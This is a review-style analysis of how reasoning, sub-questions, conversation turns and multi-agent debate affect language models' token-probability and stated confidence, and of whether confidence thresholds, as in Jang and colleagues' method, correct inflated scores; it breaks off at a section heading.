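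Welch and colleagues also tested what happens when an earlier answer stays in the model's context. The 8B Qwen model reasoned about 200 MathVista questions and answered them, then reasoned further and answered again several times in the same conversation. After a single round, the probability of its answers rose to almost 1 (a log-probability near zero). According to Welch and colleagues, the model had become more likely to repeat its earlier answers without becoming more accurate.

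This matters for Jang and colleagues' method because their prompt contains the base answer. The Qwen test differs, though, because the model had access to its earlier reasoning as well as its earlier answer, so the test does not show how much the answer alone contributed.

### Why the self-check score did not rise

Welch and colleagues found no systematic rise in the self-check probability, possibly because of their prompt. The template they print shows the model the image, the question, the options and its earlier answer, but not its reasoning trace, so the self-check doesn't include the text that made the answer so easy to predict. This would also explain why the score was unrelated to how often the trace mentioned the answer. Adding the original trace to the prompt would be a simple test of this explanation.

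The self-check probability might not rise even when the model can see its reasoning trace. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) hid 25% to 100% of the trace from vision-language models while they stated their confidence, and none of the models consistently relied on the trace's content. But that experiment measured stated confidence, and the self-check probability may respond differently.

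A score can also become less useful without rising. With prompted reasoning, the self-check's rejection ratio fell in 10 of the 16 combinations. The reasoning-trained model had a lower ratio than the direct model on all four benchmarks. On OK-VQA, its ratio was 0.19, compared with 0.47 for the direct model, although both models got 56% of answers right.

The cause could be new reasoning that the model writes during the self-check. In the step-by-step version, the prompt asks the model to explain why it is or is not confident before it replies yes or no. A reasoning-trained model would normally write such an explanation without being asked. If the explanation concludes that the answer is right, "yes" becomes easy to predict, just as the final answer does after the original trace. Welch and colleagues did not test this, but they could do so by comparing self-checks with and without the new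 explanation.

### Differences between reasoning-trained models

*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) also compared the direct and reasoning-trained 8B Qwen models, on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The score was the entropy of the answer tokens, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. Among "yes" answers, AUROC for detecting mistakes was 0.899 for the direct model and 0.492 for the reasoning-trained one, which is no better than chance. Singal had the models always pick the most likely token, whereas Welch and colleagues sampled tokens at random, so the loss of error detection does not depend on random sampling.

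GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a reasoning-trained model from another company, reached 0.716 on the same questions. Singal concludes that the collapse depends on how developers train a model. This seems plausible, but the experiment did not include a version of GLM without reasoning, and that version might have scored higher. The figures for the two reasoning-trained models are based on only 34 and 35 wrong "yes" answers.

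The average entropy of the reasoning separated correct from incorrect answers better than the entropy of the final answer did, with an AUROC of 0.647 for the reasoning-trained Qwen model and 0.759 for GLM. Implicit answer conditioning predicts this pattern, since a model's uncertainty would show during the reasoning and largely disappear by the time it writes the answer.

### From free reasoning to sub-questions

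*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on sub-questions. In one prompt, they asked the model which subproblems it must solve before answering. They compared this with direct answers and free reasoning on three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and MMLU. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a related model trained for reasoning. Each cell gives the figures for direct answers, subproblems and free reasoning, in that order. The AUROC figures are for token probabilities.

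| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, % | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | ARC-Challenge | 90.5 / 93.4 / 97.7 | 0.860 / 0.781 / 0.774 |
| Llama | CommonsenseQA | 90.2 / 89.9 / 95.0 | 0.798 / 0.762 / 0.747 |
| Llama | MMLU | 80.8 / 85.7 / 91.6 | 0.800 / 0.786 / 0.761 |
| DeepSeek | ARC-Challenge | 67.4 / 87.4 / 87.9 | 0.782 / 0.694 / 0.702 |
| DeepSeek | CommonsenseQA | 59.3 / 73.5 / 72.4 | 0.731 / 0.693 / 0.683 |
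| DeepSeek | MMLU | 54.6 / 76.9 / 77.4 | 0.718 / 0.683 / 0.642 |

Subproblems worsened the ranking in all six cases, but free reasoning worsened it more in five of them. Llama was less certain of its answers with subproblems than with free reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, the entropy over its answer options fell by 24% with subproblems and by 72% with free reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, it rose by 6% with subproblems. DeepSeek's entropy fell by at least 86% with either prompt. Splitting a question can therefore make token probabilities less useful, but the effect on confidence varies considerably between models.

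Other measures and tasks gave less consistent results. Cheng and colleagues ran 768 comparisons on factual questions and summaries, covering eight ways of detecting mistakes. AUROC fell in 440 (57%), not much more than the half expected if reasoning made no difference. For perplexity, which depends on token probabilities, AUROC fell in 64 of 96 comparisons.

Cheng and colleagues add their instruction to the main question, so the model can aim its subproblems at a particular answer and finish with a conclusion. In Jang and colleagues' method, by contrast, the model answers each sub-question without seeing the main question. A sub-answer such as "He is outside an airport terminal" makes "taxi" more likely without naming an option or ruling out the others. Sub-answers of this kind should cause less implicit answer conditioning than a full reasoning trace. The base answer, however, explicitly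 mentions an option, and it appears in every refined prompt.

A masking test could separate these influences. A researcher would keep the refined answer fixed and score it after hiding the base answer, then after hiding any words in the sub-answers that match an option, with random masking as a control. If confidence in wrong answers fell mainly when the base answer was hidden, the sub-questions would have little to do with the inflation. If confidence stayed high after both changes, the model might be treating doubtful sub-answers as facts. The researcher could then test this by replacing those sub-answers with ones that express uncertainty.

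## Does the confidence a model states in words rise as well?

Stated confidence is usually so high that it has little room to rise. The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested stated 88% confidence on average. An increase of 11 percentage points, which Jang and colleagues reported for token probabilities, would bring that average to 99%. The model in Hiremath and Hiremath's experiment started at 95% without any reasoning, so it could gain at most 5 points. A study can find almost no rise in stated confidence because the wrong answers already had scores in the nineties.

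The confidence a model states in words does not consistently rise, even when it is not already near the maximum. Some models become less overconfident when they reason, while others state more confidence in an answer just because it is presented as their own. In some tests, reasoning hardly changes the stated confidence.

Models can state lower confidence when a question warrants it. In one of Michael and colleagues' tasks, the model guesses a person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within a given range. The best possible guesses would succeed only 57% of the time. Five reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on average and succeeded 54.2% of the time. Six chat models stated 66.5% and succeeded 52.8% of the time. All eleven models were prompted to think step by step, so the prompt cannot explain the difference. The two groups of models also differ in age and size,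 but the chat models still average 64% without Claude Haiku 3, which averaged 80%.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Two of the six datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual recall. The other four come from splitting two difficult multiple-choice tests into math and non-math questions. Every model received the same instructions to reason about the question, then about its own confidence, and then choose one of ten confidence levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

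The reasoning models had better calibration error, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. In the other three, the ordinary model had a higher AUROC but a worse Brier score. Yoon and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the multiple-choice format. An ordinary model tended to state 95% confidence when its answer was among the options and 85% when it chose the closest option instead. This simple pattern helped distinguish some wrong answers from correct ones.

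The count of 33 may be slightly too high. The results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in its thinking mode are identical to three decimal places on every benchmark, which is probably a copying mistake. Without one of these two sets of results, the count would be 27 of 30, so the conclusion would still hold.

Better problem-solving does not explain the gain. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered fewer questions correctly than its ordinary counterpart (57% against 64%), but it had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). The ordinary models also expressed doubt much less often. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for example, chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers.

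### Evidence that doubling back helps

Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to what they call slow thinking, in which a model explores alternatives, checks its answer and backtracks. In one trace, the model's answer was Cleisthenes throughout, but its stated confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him.

To see whether this happens in general, they cut each trace off after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length and made the model state its answer and confidence at that point. Accuracy on the two recall datasets changed little as more of the trace was included. Calibration improved steadily in the reasoning models on nearly every measure, but it showed no consistent improvement in the ordinary models and in some cases got worse. On NonambigQA, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning. This hints at inflation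 in stated confidence in the kind of model that Jang and colleagues tested, but it does not prove that stated confidence rose, because worse ranking can also worsen a Brier score.

In the second test, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning traces and had the model state its confidence again. In one version, GPT-4.1 deleted hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it deleted every detour that did not directly support the final answer. In a third, the researchers cut the passage where the model assessed its own confidence.

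| Reasoning the model could see | TriviaQA: calibration error | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No detours | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

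Removing the detours raised calibration error to about the level seen with no reasoning. Removing the model's explicit thoughts about its confidence made little difference, so the useful part seems to be the model's doubt about the question itself.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of mean stated confidence, which can never exceed accuracy plus calibration error. With its full reasoning, R1-Distill got 49% of the NonambigQA questions right, so it stated at most 69% confidence on average. With no reasoning, it got 46% right. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, which is likely on this dataset, it stated about 82% on average with no reasoning and about 84% after reading the version without detours. Reasoning therefore lowered the model's stated confidence only when the text included the reasons for doubt.

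That last result matters for sub-questions because a set of sub-answers can resemble a trace without detours, in which every statement supports one answer. For the man at the curb, the terminal and the suitcase both suggest a taxi, and the text doesn't mention the sign. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4.1 had the final answer when it selected what to keep, whereas Jang and colleagues' models did not choose their sub-answers to fit a particular final answer.

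In a third test, Yoon and colleagues gave the ordinary models three examples of slow thinking to imitate. Calibration error fell in all three models on both recall datasets. For GLM-4 it fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA, but for the other two models it fell by only 0.02 to 0.05. Making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" at the end of their traces did not reliably help.

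### An answer that appears as the model's own

The clearest evidence that stated confidence can be inflated comes from an experiment without reasoning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, whose self-check result appeared earlier, also asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". As before, they compared placing each of the four options of an MMLU question in the model's reply with placing it in the user's message. In the example of the man at the curb, "B" would appear either as the model's own answer or as an answer supplied with the question.

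The table shows how many percentage points more confident the models were in an option when it appeared as their own. The last row is for GPT-5.2, and the other rows are averages over six open models.

| Questions | Self-check probability | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without listed options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K, basic math | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
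| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The averages combine very different results from individual models. On MMLU, stated confidence rose by 35 percentage points for Qwen3 30B but by only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

An option is equally likely to be correct however it is presented, so none of the difference in confidence is justified. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point to a group of wrong answers that received confidence near 0 when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own. They call this an ownership bias and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. In the MMLU test, however, the researchers had planted the answers, including ones the model would never have chosen. The wording of the question also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", so the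 position of the answer may not account for the full effect.

Instruction-tuned models often flatter users by going along with what a user believes. A model that did so here would be more confident in the user's answer, which is the opposite of this result.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use this finding to improve calibration. After the model answers, their method puts the question and answer together in a new prompt as the user's text, then asks how likely the answer is to be correct. This needs no retraining or access to token probabilities. On MMLU, it reduced calibration error by 0.18 on average for stated percentages and by 0.26 for phrases.

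Much of this gain may come from lowering every score. The stated percentages for a question's four options added up to about 315% (an average of 79% per option) when each appeared as the model's own answer, and 243% (an average of 61%) when each appeared as the user's. Only 25% of the options are right. By the formula for a uniform change, subtracting 18 points from every percentage would improve the Brier score by roughly 0.16, while the remedy improved it by 0.195. The remedy therefore probably does a little more than subtraction would, but the models remained badly overconfident. Where a model is underconfident, as Michael and colleagues found for science trivia, lowering its scores would make calibration worse.

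The experiment did not include sub-answers. Jang and colleagues' method puts the sub-answers in the prompt, on the user's side of the conversation, so a model's bias towards answers it appears to have given might be weaker there than when an assistant writes the sub-answers in its own turn. A model with this bias would also not necessarily favour conclusions that follow from those answers.

### More turns without more evidence

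In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra text alone raises stated confidence. They used guessing games in which a model gets one more clue each turn and names an object or a city. At some point they replaced the next clue with an exchange that contained no information, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes." Four Llama and Qwen models stated their confidence before and after this exchange, both directly and after thinking step by step.

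Stated confidence did not generally rise after the empty exchange. The change ranged from −5.3 to +3.4 points across the 16 comparisons, with an average of −0.7. However, real clues raised stated confidence by only 3.5 points on average, so it was not very sensitive to information either. It was also far too high to begin with. In the city game, the models directly stated about 76% on average but were right in about 16% of turns.

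In the city game, by contrast, the empty exchange raised the self-check probability by 11.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 14.6 for Qwen2.5 72B, but not for the other two models. In the object game, the probability fell by 3.9 points on average. A user who asks the same model "How confident are you?" and "Is this answer true?" could therefore see the first number stay flat while the second rises.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) compared such measures on the same conversations. A model answered 200 TriviaQA questions, the user replied in one of four ways, and the model answered again. The table shows the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B, which got 59.5% of its first answers right. The token score is inverse perplexity.

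| User's reply | Stated confidence | Token score | Self-check probability | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 | 57.0% |
| Agrees and asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 | 56.5% |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 | 44.5% |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 | 84.5% |

The first two rows show confidence inflation in token probabilities while stated confidence fell. The token score rose by 0.14 although the model had learned nothing and had become slightly less accurate. Welch and colleagues found much the same when their model answered repeatedly. Stated confidence also fell in the last row, even though accuracy rose by 25 points.

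Tran found the fall in stated confidence on all six sets of questions with Qwen2.5-7B but not in any other model family. With Phi-4, stated confidence rose after all four replies. Llama-3's stated numbers clustered at 0, and Tran excluded them as unreliable. The measures still disagreed with one another across models, but the −0.10 does not show that further turns generally lower stated confidence.

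### Agents that read each other's answers

Stated confidence rose when models debated. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, coding and other fields. Most setups had three to seven models, or agents, working on each task. In most tasks other than coding, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. It then read the others' answers, explanations and confidence scores and answered again, for up to five rounds.

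In debates that ended with a wrong answer, average confidence rose by 10.5 points between the first round and the last, to 89.3%. In those that ended with a right answer, it rose by 5.5 points, to 93.1%. Subtracting the rises gives starting averages of about 79% and 88%, so the gap shrank from nearly nine points to less than four.

The confidence gains for right and wrong answers may be more alike than they look. Of the debates that ended correctly, 39% finished after one round, compared with 11% of those that ended wrongly, and confidence cannot rise between rounds when there is only one. If Pitre and colleagues counted one-round debates as a change of zero, which they do not specify, the average gain in longer debates was about 9 points for right answers and 12 for wrong ones. Right answers also started closer to 100%, so their confidence had less room to rise.

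Agreement among agents can justify more confidence if they reached their answers separately. In a debate, the agents have read each other's work, so one persuasive mistake can lead several of them to the same wrong answer. An agent that is shown "taxi, 95% confident" by two others may also state 95%, even if none of them looked at the sign. A model answering its own sub-questions has no group to follow, and it receives no confidence scores unless the software adds them. The result therefore shows that stated confidence in wrong answers can rise as models exchange text, but the agents' influence on one another could account for the entire rise.

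### When the reasoning hardly matters

A model's stated confidence can also stay high regardless of what the model has written. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* examines this in small vision-language models, mainly Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It compares the original models with versions trained with VL-Calibration, a method meant to match stated confidence to accuracy. The models gave their confidence as a number from 0 to 10, and the researchers took the average of all eleven numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

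They divided each reasoning trace into a description of the image, the reasoning itself and the answer, then swapped one part for an alternative and measured how much the distribution over the eleven numbers changed. In the original 4B model, the distribution stayed almost unchanged in about 40% of cases when they swapped the description, 58–72% when they swapped the answer and 18–23% when they swapped the reasoning. After calibration training, these shares rose to 82–90% for the description, 78–89% for the answer and 34–48% for the reasoning.

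So the original model's confidence usually changed when the reasoning changed. It is also not obvious that it should change with every swap, since two different descriptions of a photograph can be equally accurate.

In the masking test mentioned earlier, stated confidence fell slightly as the researchers hid more of the reasoning trace, but rose again when they hid all of it. A model that relied on its reasoning should be least confident when the whole trace is hidden.

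The researchers also searched the traces for expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me recheck", and found them in 22.5% of the original model's traces and 57.2% of the calibrated version's. They cut the trace just before such a remark and again after the sentence that followed it, and asked for confidence in the same answer both times. The two ratings differed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49% for the calibrated version. Neither model became systematically less confident after these remarks. In one example, a trace with six such remarks ended in a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10.

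To put a number on all this, the paper introduces two trajectory-grounding scores:

self score = mean confidence with the trace visible − mean confidence with the trace hidden

pair score = mean confidence after a sound trace − mean confidence after a flawed one

For the pair score, another model wrote the correct trace. The flawed version had one error in its description, reasoning or answer. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks.

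| | 4B, original | 4B, calibrated | 8B, original | 8B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.561 | 0.768 |
| Self score | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| Pair score | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

A positive self score only means that the model states higher confidence when it can see its own trace. The paper treats this as a sign that the model uses its reasoning, but inflation would also produce a positive score. The original models were very overconfident, and their traces raised their stated confidence by 4 and 8 points. The paper treats a negative score as a defect, though a model that sensibly lowered its confidence after reading a shaky argument would get one too. Separate self scores for right and wrong answers would show whether the model is using its reasoning or inflating its confidence.

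The pair score is better evidence because it compares good reasoning with bad. It was small in the original models and smaller after training, when an error in the trace lowered confidence by only 5 to 7 points. This supports the claim that calibration training can weaken the link between confidence and reasoning, though the score fell only slightly in the 4B model.

This could happen alongside the large improvement in AUROC if a model learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. It would then state 60% confidence for crowded geometry diagrams and 95% for simple bar charts, without checking whether it had misread a particular chart. Its scores would be useful on average but would not help detect an unexpected mistake on an easy question.

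If a model's stated confidence hardly depends on the sub-answers, bad sub-answers cannot raise it much. But if splitting the question turns a right answer into a wrong one and the model states 90% confidence with and without the split, the user gets no warning of the error.

### Why the results differ

Model size and training explain part of the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues found that deleting hedges made a 32-billion-parameter text model overconfident, so its stated confidence did depend on its expressions of doubt. The vision-language models whose stated confidence did not reflect their hesitation had 4 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues also found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size. Most of the models in both papers are open models from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5.2, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on one benchmark, is well behind the current best. Potash's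 results on stated probabilities, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, suggest that the strongest recent models may do better.

A model's stated confidence can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. In the guessing games, Qwen2.5-7B stated an average confidence of between 69% and 89%, depending on the game and on whether it thought first, but was right in only 13% to 25% of turns. On Tran's TriviaQA questions, the same model was underconfident, stating 28% on average and getting 59% right. The TriviaQA questions were easier, which should have led to higher confidence, so the way the researchers asked for the number and extracted it from the reply probably had a large effect. A rise or fall of ten points in stated confidence means little if rewording the request can move the average by more than forty.

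Finally, the models saw different text when they stated their confidence. Yoon and colleagues had the model assess its confidence at the end of its own reasoning, with every detour still visible. In the MMLU test of ownership bias, the model saw only the question, a bare answer and who had apparently given it. The debating agents saw other agents' confidence. A model could be well calibrated in the first task and too trusting in the others.

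None of these experiments had a model write and answer explicit sub-questions before stating its confidence. The closest result is from Lathkar's study of questions that require several facts from retrieved documents. As Tran summarizes it, confirming one intermediate fact could make confident wrong answers more common, and complete evidence then made them less common. But the intermediate facts came from documents rather than the model's own guesses.

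A direct test could keep the answer "taxi" fixed and ask the model for its confidence with the question alone, with the two sub-answers in the user's message, and with the same sub-answers in the model's earlier turn. Another version could add "There is a sign above his head, but I can't read it." If confidence is inflated because the sub-answers mention only evidence for "taxi", that sentence should lower it. If it is inflated because the model treats the sub-answers as its own, moving them to the user's message should lower it instead. If stated confidence stays near 90% in every version, the model is not using the sub-answers when it states its confidence. Recording the answer's token probability in the same runs would show whether it rises and falls with stated confidence.

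## Do confidence thresholds correct the problem?

Confidence thresholds help software choose the right answer slightly more often, but they do not correct inflated scores. They can stop a model from splitting questions it already answers confidently, or require a new answer to score clearly higher than the old one. The software still accepts a wrong answer if its score is high enough.

### Splitting only the uncertain questions

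Khan and colleagues introduced such a threshold in 2023 to reduce what they call the second-guessing problem, where a model that splits every question changes many right answers to wrong ones. In their method, selective decomposition, the model first answers the question directly. If its confidence is above the threshold, it keeps that answer. Otherwise it writes and answers a sub-question, then answers the main question again. The new answer replaces the old one regardless of the model's confidence in it.

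Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a formula for when this kind of rule pays off:

gain = (1 − a) × w × r − a × f × d

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, w is the share of wrong answers that fall below the threshold, and f is the share of right answers that fall below it. Among the answers below the threshold, a second attempt corrects a share r of the wrong ones and changes a share d of the right ones to wrong answers.

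Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a second attempt corrects 20% of the wrong answers but changes 25% of the right ones to wrong. Redoing every question corrects 8 answers and loses 15, for a net loss of 7. Now suppose the model redoes only the answers with confidence below a threshold, and these include 30 of the wrong answers and only 12 of the right ones. At the same rates, redoing them corrects 6 answers and loses 3, for a net gain of 3.

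Khan and colleagues' results follow this pattern. Splitting every A-OKVQA question slightly lowered their smaller BLIP-2 model's accuracy, but splitting only the third it was least confident about raised accuracy by 1.2 points. This is a best-case figure, because the researchers report the gain at whichever threshold worked best on each dataset. The larger model gained more than 20 points on two sets of medical images, but the best threshold there meant splitting 99% of the questions. Its direct answers were right only 5% to 6% of the time, so splitting could turn very few correct answers into wrong ones, and there was little need for a threshold.

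BLIP-2 is far behind current models, but thresholds have not become reliably useful with newer ones. Chen and colleagues studied models that review and revise their own answers. The smallest models changed many answers, but their confidence poorly predicted which answers needed changing. Confidence was more informative in models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, but these models rarely changed an answer. Only one combination of model and task looked even marginally suitable for a threshold, and the gain on held-out questions was negligible.

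### The two-threshold rule

Jang and colleagues also stop when the base answer is confident enough, but they add a second threshold for the refined answer:

1. If the base score is at least τ₁, keep the base answer and skip the sub-questions.
2. Otherwise, switch to the refined answer if its score is at least the base score plus τ₂.
3. If it is not, keep the base answer.

Suppose τ₁ = 0.7 and τ₂ = 0.1, and the model's base answer about the man at the curb is "bus", which is correct, with a score of 0.55. That score is below τ₁, so the model writes and answers sub-questions. If the refined answer is "taxi" with a score of 0.62, the software keeps "bus", because "taxi" needed to score at least τ₂ higher than "bus", or 0.65. With a score of 0.68, "taxi" would replace the correct answer.

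The second threshold changes the outcome only when the refined answer's score is higher by less than 0.1. In the lithium and cleaning questions, picking the answer with the higher score would have given the same results.

The rule also has no effect when the model gives the same wrong answer both times. In the original version of the curb example, both answers are "taxi", so the software returns "taxi" whether or not it switches.

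### Tuning and accuracy

Jang and colleagues chose the thresholds separately for each benchmark by trying values in steps of 0.1, from 0 to 1 for τ₁ and from −1 to 1 for τ₂, for a total of 231 pairs. A negative τ₂ allows a refined answer to replace the base answer even when its score is lower.

With τ₁ at 0, the software always keeps the base answer, so the best pair of thresholds can never do worse than direct answering on the questions used for tuning. Matching or beating direct answering in all 23 comparisons is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Jang and colleagues say they tuned the thresholds on validation sets and also reported most results on validation sets, and it isn't clear whether they used separate questions for each. Nearly all the gains were statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the test doesn't account for the search over 231 pairs.

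Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 2.1 points on MMLU, 5.7 on MMLU-Pro, 3.1 on StrategyQA, 1.7 on MMMU and 3.5 on EgoSchema. The other four models gained between 0 and 4.2 points. The table compares the accuracy (in percent) and token use of several methods for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Token use is relative to a direct answer, with each generated token counted as four input tokens.

| Method | MMLU | MMMU | EgoSchema | Cost on MMLU |
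|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.1 | 50.2 | 68.0 | 1 |
| Tuned thresholds | 69.2 | 51.9 | 71.5 | 5.7 |
| Tuned thresholds, stopping at the first refined score above 0.85 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 71.5 | 3.5 |
| Thresholds fixed at 0.7 and 0.1 | 69.1 | unclear | 71.2 | not given |
| Normalized scores | 68.9 | 51.4 | 71.2 | not given |
| One reasoned answer | 65.3 | 49.8 | 62.3 | 7.2 |
| Majority of 5 reasoned answers | 68.3 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 35.7 |
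| Majority of 40 reasoned answers | 71.0 | 56.6 | 69.0 | about 286 (estimated) |

Fixed thresholds of 0.7 and 0.1 did almost as well as tuned ones. For MMMU, the paper's comparison lists 62.6% for direct answers, 65.7% for tuned thresholds and 65.6% for fixed ones. The first two are the StrategyQA figures from the paper's main results, so the third is probably a StrategyQA result too. Jang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the fixed thresholds. If they chose them after seeing the tuned results, the comparison was not an independent test.

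The method kept most of its gain with one candidate per question instead of four, improving by 1.6 points on MMLU, 1.1 on MMMU and 2.2 on EgoSchema. A single unchecked sub-question did worse on all three benchmarks. The thresholds probably account for much of the difference, although the single-candidate version also used two sub-questions instead of one. Jang and colleagues write that comparing base and refined scores without a margin brought only a slight improvement, but they give no figures.

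Part of the gain could also come from the format of the replies. Chen and colleagues found that revising an answer often raised accuracy because the software could not read the first reply but could read the second. Where unreadable replies were common, this affected accuracy more than changes in the answers did. In Jang and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 4B's direct answers were right 45.9% of the time on StrategyQA, a yes-or-no test where random guessing would get about 50%. Unreadable replies could explain that, but so could a bias towards "yes" or "no", and counting the unreadable replies would show which it was.

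### Normalization and voting

Jang and colleagues also tried normalizing the scores instead of using a margin. They rescaled base and refined scores separately so that each set had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

normalized score = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The software then picked the answer with the higher normalized score. If both sets of scores have the same spread, this is the same as using a margin equal to the average rise in confidence.

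Normalization was 0.3 to 0.5 points less accurate than tuned thresholds. Jang and colleagues conclude that normalization cannot align the two sets of scores well enough. But the differences are small, and the thresholds had the advantage of being tuned on labelled answers. Normalization uses a mean and a standard deviation, which can be computed without labels, so it looks like a reasonable substitute for the margin when no labelled data is available.

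Majority voting over 40 reasoned answers was more accurate than the threshold method by 1.8 points on MMLU and 4.7 points on MMMU, but 2.5 points less accurate on EgoSchema. On EgoSchema, a single reasoned answer was 5.7 points less accurate than a direct one, and voting only just made up that loss.

Voting also takes much more compute. Jang and colleagues do not report the compute for 40 answers, but scaling up from five answers gives about 286 times as much as a direct answer. The threshold method takes less mainly because it stops at the base answer on about 68% of MMLU questions. The other 32% take about 16 times as much compute as a direct answer. The overall accuracy gain of 2.1 points comes entirely from these questions, so accuracy on them rose by about 6.6 points.

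### Shifts that differ between questions

A margin of 0.1 roughly cancels an average rise of 0.11, but it works poorly if the rise varies between questions. Suppose the added text raises the score by 0.22 on half the questions and not at all on the rest:

| | Base answer | Refined answer without inflation | Refined answer as scored | Result with a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inflation | 0.55 (wrong) | 0.62 (right) | 0.62 | Keeps the wrong answer |
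| Inflation of 0.22 | 0.55 (right) | 0.50 (wrong) | 0.72 | Switches to the wrong answer |

The software makes the wrong choice on both questions, although the margin is nearly equal to the average confidence inflation. A larger margin would correct only the second choice, and a smaller margin would correct only the first.

The average shift also varies between models. In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 980 MMLU questions directly, after reasoning, and with some of their internal layers skipped or repeated. They scored each answer by its inverse perplexity and used the reasoned answer unless another answer beat its score by a margin. They chose the margin using some subjects and tested it on the others.

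| Rule | Average accuracy, % | Llama 3.1 8B, % |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the reasoned answer | 69.2 | 62.9 |
| Use the highest score | 69.6 | 52.4 |
| Use the highest score after converting scores to percentiles | 70.0 | 56.1 |
| Leave the reasoned answer only for a clear lead | 71.2 | 62.5 |

Llama's median score was 0.87 for direct answers and 0.59 for reasoned ones, the opposite of the rise Jang and colleagues found. Picking the highest score therefore often meant rejecting a better answer reached by reasoning, and a margin in favour of direct answers would have made this problem worse. Fu and colleagues found that reasoning raised confidence in two Llama models, but they scored only the answer letter, whereas Štefánik and colleagues scored the option's full text. The direction of the shift can therefore depend on how researchers measure confidence.

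The margin mostly prevented bad switches. At least one of the three answers was right on 81.6% of questions, so a rule that always picked a right answer when there was one would have gained 12.4 points over always using the reasoned answer. The margin gained 2 points, about a sixth of that.

### Confident mistakes

A confidently wrong base answer passes the first threshold, so the method tries nothing else. Jang and colleagues do not report how many of these accepted answers were wrong, but a similar experiment gives some indication. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) had three models reason only when confidence in the direct answer was low. They used a labelled 10% of the questions to find a threshold that would save as much reasoning as possible while keeping accuracy within one point of always reasoning.

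When each model used the confidence score that worked best for it to decide whether to skip reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B answered 32% of questions directly, Qwen3-32B 26% and Qwen3-8B 9%. The published averages imply that about 15%, 10% and 24% of those direct answers, respectively, were wrong. Reasoning would have corrected only some of these errors, about 1.3% of all questions, so skipping it did little harm to accuracy. But a user who trusts high scores would accept all the wrong direct answers.

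No single score worked for every model. The gap between the two most likely tokens worked best for GPT-OSS-20B, but for Qwen3-32B it led to reasoning on every question. The self-check probability was best for both Qwen models. Stated confidence saved almost no reasoning, because the chosen thresholds still triggered it on at least 99% of questions.

Lowering the threshold for reasoning also corrects only some confident mistakes. *CAMEL* (2026) uses a similar threshold to decide when a model should reconsider its judgment of which of two replies is better. When models reconsidered confident mistakes that the threshold had let through, they corrected some but left many wrong.

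### The score attached to the chosen answer

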